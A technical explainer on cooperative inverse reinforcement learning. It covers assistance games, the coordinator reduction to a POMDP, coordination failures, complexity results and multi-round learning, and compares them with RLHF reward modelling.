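# Solving cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and why language models were trained on human comparisons instead

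## CIRL games and reward models: the basic definitions

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without fully knowing what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting machines to act on people's real objectives when people often misstate them. The model is a game played by a human and a "robot", which can be any artificial agent. Both players earn the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Later work mostly uses the broader name "assistance game".

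Developers of language models have mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. They ask people to judge a model's outputs, fit a scoring function to the judgments, and train the model to score well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as part of the dominant way of training general AI assistants, and assistance games as a promising but poorly studied alternative. Comparing the two requires a few definitions from decision theory, which a small example makes easier to follow.

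### The cooking game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat, no tomatoes) or tomato soup (one unit of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every step, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they complete the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise.

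The human may not name the dish. Malik and colleagues impose this rule to imitate how hard it is for people to specify what they want. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every recipe. Larger versions of the game add recipes and ingredients but keep the other rules the same.

The game is hard for the robot because the recipes overlap. Both dishes need meat and at least one unit of bread, so a human who starts with either reveals little. A human who adds a tomato reveals the recipe, because the sandwich contains none. The robot can do some useful work before it knows the recipe, but eventually it has to choose one.

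### Planning with a known reward and with a hidden one

Suppose first that the robot cooks alone and knows the recipe. It then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made in sequence. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the kitchen, the state is the number of units of each ingredient prepared so far. The reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as representing the quality of a state, action or trajectory.

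A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value in a state is the total reward an agent following it can expect from then on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

When the recipe is hidden from the robot, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state and receives observations that carry partial information about it. Here the recipe is the hidden part of the state and the human's actions are the observations. The latest observation is usually not enough to act on, since earlier ones also hold evidence. Instead of storing the whole history, the robot can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible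 hidden states. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), restates the classic result that an optimal policy needs nothing from the past except this belief.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a human who wants soup begins with bread, meat or tomatoes, each with probability 1/3, while a human who wants a sandwich begins with bread or meat, each with probability 1/2. The robot starts with probability 1/2 for each recipe and sees the human prepare bread. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of bread under that recipe, which gives 1/4 for the sandwich and 1/6 for the soup. It then rescales these to add up to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. If the human had prepared tomatoes instead, the probability of soup would have risen to 1.

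If the robot assumed that the human chose by a different policy, it would draw a different conclusion from the same unit of bread. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games: the robot's belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

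A solution to a POMDP must specify what the agent does after each possible observation. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the robot starts by preparing meat. If the human prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice; if she prepares tomatoes, it adds another batch; if she prepares meat as well, it does nothing.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward signal and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function that the behavior maximizes. IRL usually assumes that the observed person acts optimally or nearly so. A common model of nearly optimal behavior is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices converge on the best action. Many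 reward functions can usually explain the same behavior, so Bayesian versions of IRL return a probability distribution over reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in relying on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for alignment, where a robot watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

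The other flaw is harder to fix because it lies in IRL's assumption that the human performs the task efficiently, as though no robot were present. Efficient demonstrations are often a poor way to teach. Someone who wanted a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps, point out the backup supplies and warn about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what an unfamiliar button does, but standard IRL doesn't account for such questions or for the human's teaching.

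### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into one game, which they define as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking game | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | World states | Units of each ingredient prepared so far | Both see the current state |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions of the human and of the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing | Each sees what the other did |
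| T | Probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | The counts go up by what the two prepared | Both |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ | The recipes | Both know the set; only the human sees the true θ |
| R | Reward, as a function of state, both actions and θ | 1 for the desired dish, 0 otherwise | Both know the function, which the robot cannot evaluate without θ |
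| P₀ | Distribution over the initial state and θ | Equal probability for each recipe | Both |
| γ | Discount factor | Weight of later rewards | Both |

The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, and receive the same reward. The robot's policy depends on past states and actions but not past rewards, so the robot has to infer θ from the human's actions rather than from the rewards. The players act simultaneously in the 2016 definition, whereas in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version the human moves first and the robot responds.

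A policy pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) says how both players behave. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the shared reward, averaged over the draws from P₀:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

An optimal policy pair is one that makes J as large as possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward leads the human to teach and the robot to learn, even though the definition mentions neither. The robot receives the same reward as the human and chooses better actions the more it knows about θ, so it benefits from learning about θ. The human's actions affect the robot's belief about θ, which affects the robot's actions and therefore her later reward. She may therefore do better by giving up some reward now to help the robot learn θ.

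A second small game, about making office supplies, illustrates this. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her immediate reward, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own move, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

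Making one paperclip and one staple, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making 92 staples is worth 92(1 − θ), and making 92 paperclips is worth 92θ. Making one of each first is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A demonstrator who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

This incentive also separates CIRL from its closest forerunner, the hidden-goal MDP, which Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. As in CIRL, an assistant sees the state of the world and a person's actions but not her goal, and it acts to maximize her expected reward. Her goal might be a dish she wants to cook or a folder she wants to open. But the tuple that defines a hidden-goal MDP includes the person's policy, which maps the state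 and her goal to probabilities over actions and need not be optimal, so she is modeled as part of the environment. Since her policy does not depend on what the assistant believes, she cannot decide to teach it anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this treatment of the human the key difference between the two models.

### What it can mean to solve such a game

"Solving" a CIRL game can mean any of three tasks, and a good solution to one can be a bad solution to another.

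Most of the theory addresses how to find an optimal policy pair. A single planner chooses both policies at once to maximize J, so it can also decide what the human's actions signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, and they show that the search reduces to a single-agent POMDP. They also warn that computing this pair is not the same as building a robot that works with real people, because people can't be programmed.

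Finding the robot's best response is a more modest task. The human's policy is fixed, which leaves only one decision-maker, and the robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward given the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game where the human first demonstrates and the robot then acts alone. They show that if the human demonstrates as if in isolation, the robot's best response is to infer the reward by IRL and maximize its expected value. They also prove that in some such games the human's best response to that robot is to demonstrate differently, as she does with the paperclips. A robot can therefore respond perfectly to its model of the human while the pair earns less reward than it could.

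The fixed human policy often leaves out the robot's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's actions depend only on the state and θ, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in that paper establishes only that an optimal pair exists whose policies depend on the state and the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise include the belief in the human's optimal policy. Omitting it is convenient, but the modeled human then cannot deliberately adjust to what the robot has understood so far.

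When no planner controls both players, they must independently arrive at policies that fit together. A game may have several optimal pairs of policies, and the result can be very bad if each player picks half of a different pair. In a stark example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the human is still learning which of several slot-machine arms pays best, and the robot sees her choices but not her winnings. She can report her results by repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, or by doing the reverse. Either code works well if the robot reads it correctly, but if the robot expects the opposite code, the team can end up with the lowest possible reward. Her actions in this example affect the world only through the robot, so nothing about them favors one reading over the other.

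The 2016 paper left coordination to future work, and coordination has received less attention than planning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study it through repeated play and give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting. They measure performance by "assistance regret", the gap between the reward the two players accumulate and the reward the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

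### Reward models, and when the uncertainty ends

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output, such as a chatbot's answer to a request, and returns a score. To build one from comparisons, developers show people two outputs for the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the function until preferred outputs tend to score higher. In batch comparison-based reward modelling, developers collect many judgments first, fit the function to them, and then train a policy to produce outputs that score well. In the kitchen example, they would ask people to compare pairs of meals and fit the scoring function to those judgments before the robot ever met its user.

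The two approaches therefore differ in when they deal with uncertainty about the reward. A CIRL robot holds a belief over θ while it works, revises that belief after each human action, and can choose an action partly to learn about θ from the human's response. Batch reward modelling fixes an estimate of the reward before use, and the policy is then trained as though that estimate were the true reward.

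Even with a fixed reward estimate, a language model's answer depends on what the user writes, and the model can learn to ask questions if the people who judge its outputs reward questions. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in practice, training for highly rated single answers discourages clarifying questions and hedged replies. They advocate CIRL, but their point about the objective is sound, because a single score does not account for the possibility that two users who write the same words want different things.

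A robot can sometimes fix its estimate of θ without doing worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot acts alone and will learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximize the average reward under its current belief. In the office-supplies game, if that belief is spread evenly over θ from 0 to 1/3, the robot should act as though θ were 1/6. Staying uncertain helps only when the robot will still receive evidence about what this particular user wants and can still change what it does in response.

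## How a CIRL game becomes a single-agent planning problem

A CIRL game has two decision-makers, but the standard methods for solving POMDPs allow only one. The game is a kind of decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share a reward but receive different observations. In CIRL, the two agents' observations differ only in that the human sees θ.

This small difference rules out the usual approach, in which a single agent bases every decision on its belief about the hidden state. Two agents with different information hold different beliefs, and the best action for each depends on what the other will do. In the kitchen, the robot can't interpret a unit of bread without knowing the human's policy, and the human can't choose well between bread and tomatoes without knowing how the robot will interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues resolve this circular dependence with a construction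 from control engineering.

### The coordinator

Controllers in sensor networks or smart grids often work as a team while sharing only part of what they know. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) adds an imaginary coordinator to such a team. The coordinator sees only the information available to every controller. Because the right action for a controller may also depend on its private information, the coordinator gives each controller a "prescription", which assigns an action to every value that private information could take. The controller then performs the action assigned to the value it has.

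The smallest example in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) has two controllers. Both see one shared binary signal, each also sees a private binary signal, and each picks one of two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the team has 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can instead wait for the shared signal and then choose a prescription for each controller, which assigns an action to each value of the private signal. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal, or 32 comparisons in total. The saving grows with the number of stages. In a two-stage version, the count falls from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to about 2¹⁴, or 16,000.

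The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because the coordinator's choices depend only on shared information. Each controller can work out which prescriptions the coordinator would issue and carry out its own. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any strategies the controllers might follow. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the expected cost is the same in both cases, so the best strategy for the coordinator yields the best strategies for the team. The coordinator is a single decision-maker that remembers everything it has seen but can't see the full state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP.

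### What the coordinator chooses in CIRL

The shared information in a CIRL game is the history of world states and actions. The robot has no other information, and the human's only other information is θ. The coordinator therefore prescribes an action for the robot and a decision rule δ for the human, which assigns one of her actions to each possible value of θ. The human's best policy in the office-supplies game is such a rule, with one action for each of three ranges of θ.

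The 2014 chapter by Nayyar and colleagues contains a communication problem with nearly the same structure as CIRL. An encoder observes a changing source and sends symbols over a noisy channel to a decoder, which estimates the source. The decoder has no private information, so the coordinator chooses its estimate directly, but gives the encoder a rule for turning its observations into symbols. The human in CIRL resembles the encoder, and the robot resembles the decoder. However, θ, which corresponds to the source, never changes, and the human's actions, such as adding bread or tomatoes, contribute to the meal as well as conveying information about θ.

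Malik and colleagues write out the resulting POMDP. In the notation of the CIRL game, it has these parts:

| Part of the POMDP | In the reduced game |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The pair (s, θ) |
| Action | The pair (δ, aᴿ): a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot |
| Observation | The human's action, aᴴ = δ(θ) |
| Transition | The world state changes according to T, given s, δ(θ) and aᴿ; θ stays the same |
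| Reward | R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved (Theorem 1) that every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same reward. A kitchen with 20 possible combinations of prepared ingredients and six recipes would have 120 hidden states.

In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each agent's private history of observations. If the human received a private yes-or-no signal at every step, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and a prescription would need an entry for each. CIRL avoids this growth because θ is the human's only private information and she receives it once. The growth does occur in the slot-machine example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, because the human's private record of winnings gets longer with every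 pull.

Before publication, a conference reviewer called Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 "either wrong or not clear enough", because it has the robot simulate the coordinator even though the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human. Another reviewer asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP. The general construction withstands the first objection. To simulate the coordinator, the robot has to know which decision rule the coordinator would choose, and that depends only on the shared history. The robot doesn't need θ, which matters only when the human applies the rule. The theorem's wording also leaves out that the two players can carry out whatever the coordinator plans, but Nayyar and colleagues' equivalence result shows that they can.

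The theorem implies Corollary 1, that some optimal policy pair depends on the past only through the current world state and the robot's belief about θ. Together, the state and the belief are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history isn't needed to act optimally. At each step they determine the robot's action and the human's decision rule, which she then applies to her θ to choose her action.

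The human must therefore know the robot's belief as well. She can calculate it if she knows the prior distribution P₀, because the belief depends only on P₀, the shared history and the decision rules. A reviewer of the 2016 paper found it strange that both players should know a probability distribution over something the human already knows, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's initial belief. This reading is sensible, but the human still has to know P₀, because if she misjudges the robot's initial belief, she will also misjudge what her actions teach it.

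### Updating the belief under a decision rule

Suppose the robot holds belief b, the coordinator has chosen decision rule δ, and the human then takes action aᴴ. The new belief is

b′(θ) = b(θ) · 1[δ(θ) = aᴴ] / Σ b(θ′) · 1[δ(θ′) = aᴴ]

where the sum runs over all θ′ in Θ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the standard POMDP update with most of its terms gone. The full version also contains the probability of the next world state, but that probability depends on the two actions and not directly on θ, so it cancels. What remains is a simple procedure: rule out every θ for which δ prescribes some other action, then rescale the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1.

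To see the update at work, take meat out of the kitchen. A sandwich now needs two units of bread, and soup needs one unit of bread and two of tomatoes. Any surplus ingredient spoils the dish. Each player can prepare bread, prepare tomatoes or do nothing, and the robot starts with probability 1/2 for each dish. Two of the available decision rules are:

- Prepare bread, whichever dish she wants.
- Prepare bread if she wants a sandwich, and tomatoes if she wants soup.

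How much the robot learns from seeing bread depends on the rule the human follows. If she follows "bread for either dish", the robot always sees bread. The new probability of a sandwich is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2, so the robot has learned nothing. If she follows "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" and prepares bread, the probability of a sandwich becomes (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1. If she prepares tomatoes, it becomes 0.

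With more recipes, a rule can narrow down the dish without identifying it. For example, we can add bruschetta, made from one unit of each ingredient, and give each of the three dishes probability 1/3. If the rule is bread for a sandwich or bruschetta, and tomatoes for soup, then a robot that sees bread assigns probability 1/2 to the sandwich, 1/2 to the bruschetta and 0 to the soup.

The coordinator compares decision rules by the reward they lead to, so information counts only as far as it raises that reward. In the two-dish example, suppose the players have two steps and earn 1 if the right dish is ready at the end. Under the rule "bread for either dish", the chance of success is at most 1/2. If the robot also prepares bread, for example, there are two units of bread and soup is no longer possible. If the robot does nothing, it has to guess the dish at the second step, because a sandwich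 then needs one more unit of bread while soup needs tomatoes from both players.

If the human prepares bread when the goal is a sandwich and tomatoes when it is soup, and the robot prepares bread, the pair always succeeds. After one step, either the sandwich is complete or the soup needs one more unit of tomatoes, and the robot knows which.

### The number of joint actions

The price of the small state space is a large action space. A decision rule makes a separate choice from the human's |Aᴴ| actions for each value of θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules. The coordinator pairs each of them with each robot action, which gives |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| joint actions. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and the numbers are:

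| Recipes | Decision rules for the human | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3² = 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 3³ = 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 243 |
| 5 | 3⁵ = 243 | 729 |
| 6 | 3⁶ = 729 | 2,187 |

Each additional recipe adds one value of θ to the hidden state but triples the number of joint actions. When meat is an ingredient again, each player has four actions, and six recipes give 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 joint actions. In the office-supplies game, θ can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many decision rules.

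These numbers compound when a solver looks ahead. Exact POMDP methods work with conditional plans, each of which combines an action with a further plan for every observation that may follow. In the two-ingredient kitchen, a two-step plan contains one joint action for the first step and one for each of the three actions the human might take. Two recipes give 27⁴ = 531,441 such plans, and four recipes give 243⁴, about 3.5 billion. If the solver chose only among the robot's three actions, there would be 3⁴ = 81. Solvers discard inferior plans as they go, but only after generating them.

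Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger action space and may still be very hard to solve. They consider the reduction useful anyway, because it shows that CIRL games are much easier than general Dec-POMDPs and lets researchers apply existing POMDP algorithms to them. Malik and colleagues later removed the decision rules from the search.

### What the reduction takes for granted

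The reduction is exact, but it assumes a planner who controls both players. This is a normal assumption in Nayyar and colleagues' field, where the decision-makers are sensors, encoders and controllers that an engineer programs in advance. In CIRL, one of the decision-makers is a person, who can't be programmed this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call optimal policy pairs "only part of the story". They suggest using the human's half of the solution to train people to be better teachers. A person who had learned the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" would get more from a robot that expected them to follow it. But this moves some of the work of alignment from the machine to its user, who must learn whatever rules the planner found.

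Training would also have to settle which optimal pair to use, because there may be several. In the two-step kitchen, six of the 27 joint actions at the first step allow the pair to succeed every time. In two of the six, the robot prepares bread but the human follows different rules:

- Do nothing if she wants a sandwich, and prepare tomatoes if she wants soup.
- Prepare bread if she wants a sandwich, and do nothing if she wants soup.

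Each rule works perfectly if both players use it. Suppose the human follows "nothing for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" while the robot expects "bread for a sandwich, nothing for soup". If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, so the robot becomes certain that she wants soup and ruins the sandwich by adding tomatoes. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which the robot's rule doesn't prescribe for either dish. The denominator of the belief update is then zero, so the robot's belief is undefined.

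This failure doesn't show up in the reduction, because a single coordinator always picks one pair and both players follow it. A reviewer of the 2016 paper asked for more discussion of multiple solutions, which the paper mentions only in a footnote. Hadfield-Menell's thesis covers robustness to variation in the human's strategy separately from its chapter on solving CIRL games.

One method is to hold one player's policy fixed, improve the other's, and alternate until they reach a stable point, where neither can gain by changing alone. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this generally stops short of the best joint strategy. A technical note, *General cooperative inverse RL convergence*, extends CIRL to worlds that the players see only partly and gives conditions under which they approach a stable point, up to a small error. The note describes those conditions as "arguably very strong".

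The human must also follow the agreed decision rule without error. Malik and colleagues observe that the robot policy produced by the reduction is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action. Suppose the agreed rule is "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", and a human who wants soup reaches for the bread by mistake. The robot's belief update then sets the probability of soup to exactly 0. Since each later update multiplies the old probability by 0 or 1, nothing she does afterwards can raise it again.

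## What complexity theory proves about solving CIRL

Complexity theory studies how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. For games like CIRL, the problem is usually to decide whether, given a game, a number of steps and a target K, some policy or pair of policies has an expected reward of at least K. The game is described in tables that list every state, action, probability and reward. Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial function of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

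| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time |

Each class contains those above it. P and NEXP are known to differ, but nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

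### Results for the general models

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis placed the two single-agent models in this ordering in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Solving an MDP is P-complete, so polynomial-time algorithms exist. Solving a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm even less likely than for NP-complete problems. Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't help in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms either can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one or could do so only if complexity classes such as P and NP were equal.

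Dec-POMDPs are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) proved that they are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents, as long as there are fewer steps than states. Since P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, and an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

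The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover an n × n floor with square tiles, following rules about which types may lie next to or above each other, with a specified tile in one corner. The puzzle gives n in binary, so eleven digits are enough to describe a floor of more than a million squares (n = 1,024).

Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square without knowing the other's square. The agents lose a point if their tiles break a rule, or if they name different tiles for the same square. They can be certain of losing no points only if both policies encode the same valid tiling of the whole floor. Deciding whether such policies exist is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

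Each agent in these hard games has private information, whereas only the human does in CIRL, so they aren't CIRL games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that Bernstein and colleagues obtained a "NEXP-hard bound" by reducing a CIRL game to a general Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues' paper contains no such reduction, and reducing CIRL to a Dec-POMDP would show only that CIRL is no harder than Dec-POMDPs.

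The finite-horizon results also don't cover the 2016 definition of CIRL, which has no last step. For POMDPs with an infinite horizon, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that the yes-or-no question is undecidable, with or without discounting, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every POMDP. Discounting still makes approximation possible. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the hundredth step add less than 0.0003 to the discounted total, so a planner can ignore them.

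Solving a CIRL game is decidable if the game has finitely many states, actions and values of θ and a coordinator controls both players. Under the belief update from the previous section, each human action either rules out a value of θ or leaves it in. The belief therefore depends only on the starting belief and the set of values that remain, and there are at most 2^|Θ| − 1 such sets. In a kitchen with 20 combinations of prepared ingredients and six recipes, the coordinator can encounter at most 20 × 63 = 1,260 combinations of state and belief. Its problem is an ordinary MDP with at most 1,260 states, which standard methods can solve exactly. This argument fails for a human who acts partly at random, as a Boltzmann-rational person does, because the robot's belief can then take infinitely many values.

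### The direction of a reduction

To prove that CIRL is hard, one has to rewrite a problem already known to be hard as a CIRL game. Reducing CIRL to a POMDP goes in the other direction. It shows that solving CIRL is no harder than solving POMDPs, apart from the computation needed to rewrite it, so the intractability of POMDPs does not imply that CIRL is intractable. For example, every MDP is a POMDP with nothing hidden, yet MDPs can be solved in polynomial time.

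The reduction to a POMDP does give an upper bound, but applying the PSPACE result directly to the reduced POMDP would allow an exponential amount of memory. The result limits memory to a polynomial in the length of the POMDP's tables. These tables are exponentially longer in |Θ| than the description of the original game, because the reduced POMDP has an action for every decision rule.

A planner can avoid this by never writing out the tables. It can work through the game one step at a time, trying one decision rule, recording its value, and reusing the same memory for the next rule. A decision rule is a list of |Θ| actions, so polynomial memory is enough as long as the number of steps is also polynomial in the size of the game. Finite-horizon CIRL is therefore in PSPACE, although this procedure may take exponential time.

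### Hardness and easy cases for hidden goals

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that finding the assistant's best policy in a hidden-goal MDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect.

Fern and colleagues give the full proof, which encodes logical formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …", followed by clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a possible goal, and the person secretly draws one. She then sets the "for every" variables by flipping coins, and the assistant chooses values for the "there is" variables. The assistant earns 1 if the secret clause ends up true. Since it doesn't know which clause that is, it can guarantee the reward only if it can make all of them true however the coins fall, which is possible exactly when the formula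 is true.

This result is closest to the problem of finding the robot's best response, because the person's policy is part of the input. It doesn't prove that optimal policy pairs in CIRL are as hard to find. A person who shared the reward and could choose her policy would set her variables to make her clause true instead of flipping coins. The proof also uses a state that records whether the secret clause is true yet, so the effect of an action depends on the goal, whereas CIRL's transition distribution T doesn't depend on θ.

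Fern and colleagues call the hard cases "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They therefore study a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, in which each of the person's actions has a matching helper action. In one example, a person walks through a grid of rooms separated by doors, and the assistant can open a door before she reaches it. If the door suits her goal, she accepts the help, which earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, she carries on without penalty.

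Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment can behave randomly. But Fern and Tadepalli show that a simple "myopic" rule comes close to the best policy. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what the person has done so far. At each step it offers the help that would be acceptable under the largest share of those goals, weighted by their initial probabilities, without planning further ahead.

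Each rejected offer at least halves the total initial probability of the goals still on the list. Suppose eight goals are equally likely and the assistant opens a door that suits five of them. If the person ignores it, at most three goals remain. If the best available door suits only three, whatever the person does instead also suits at most three, so at most three remain. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the initial goal distribution, a measure of uncertainty that can't exceed log₂ of the number of goals.

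With 64 equally likely goals, the person rejects at most six offers, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. An assistant that knew her goal would have no offers rejected. No rule can do much better in every case, because in some games with 64 goals every assistant averages at least three rejections. The general limit, log₂ of the number of goals, also holds for an assistant that wrongly treats all goals as equally likely.

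Further restrictions make exact solutions easier:

- If the person has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the myopic rule earns the highest possible expected reward. In an environment without randomness, an assistant can also minimize the worst-case number of rejections in polynomial time.
- If she may have several acceptable actions, up to some fixed number, minimizing the worst case in such an environment becomes NP-complete. In the example with the doors, that number is two.

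These guarantees depend on wrong help being harmless, so they don't apply to the cooking game, where a robot can ruin a sandwich by adding tomatoes too early.

### Learning to assist over many short rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) study a setting in which the human's policy isn't fixed. The human and the assistant repeat a one-step game for T rounds. In each round, the human acts on her current preference θ, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

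The human's policy assigns one of her M_H actions to each of N possible preferences, and the assistant's policy assigns one of its M_A actions to each human action, so there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, this is 5¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁰.

For each assistant policy, a planner can find the human's best reply by checking, for each preference, which of her actions leads to the highest reward, so it doesn't have to compare all these pairs. This leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 assistant policies to compare in the example, but with 20 actions for each player there would be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

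To search this space, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat an assistant policy as a set of pairs, one for each human action, that match the action with the assistant's response. For a given preference, the set's value is the reward of its best pair, because the human will choose that one. This value is submodular, meaning that adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to part of that set. For example, if a set already satisfies six of ten preferences, a pair that satisfies four by itself adds at most four, and fewer if the set already satisfies some of them.

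The algorithm first assigns fractional weights to responses, such as 1/2 each to two responses to the same human action. This produces a convex optimization problem, which existing methods can handle in polynomial time. It then draws an actual policy at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The random draw can lose value. Suppose five pairs, each with a different human action, would satisfy the human equally well, and each has weight 1/5. The weights add up to 1, so she counts as fully satisfied in the fractional solution. But if the algorithm draws each response independently, the probability that the policy contains at least one of the five pairs is only 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67%. As the number of pairs grows, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

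This guarantees that the players earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than T. When they learn separately, the human runs the algorithm above and plays her half of the policy it selects. The assistant runs a separate learning routine for each human action and updates it using the rewards. The assistant has to adjust each time the human switches policies, so the human's algorithm keeps switches rare by reusing the same random numbers in every draw.

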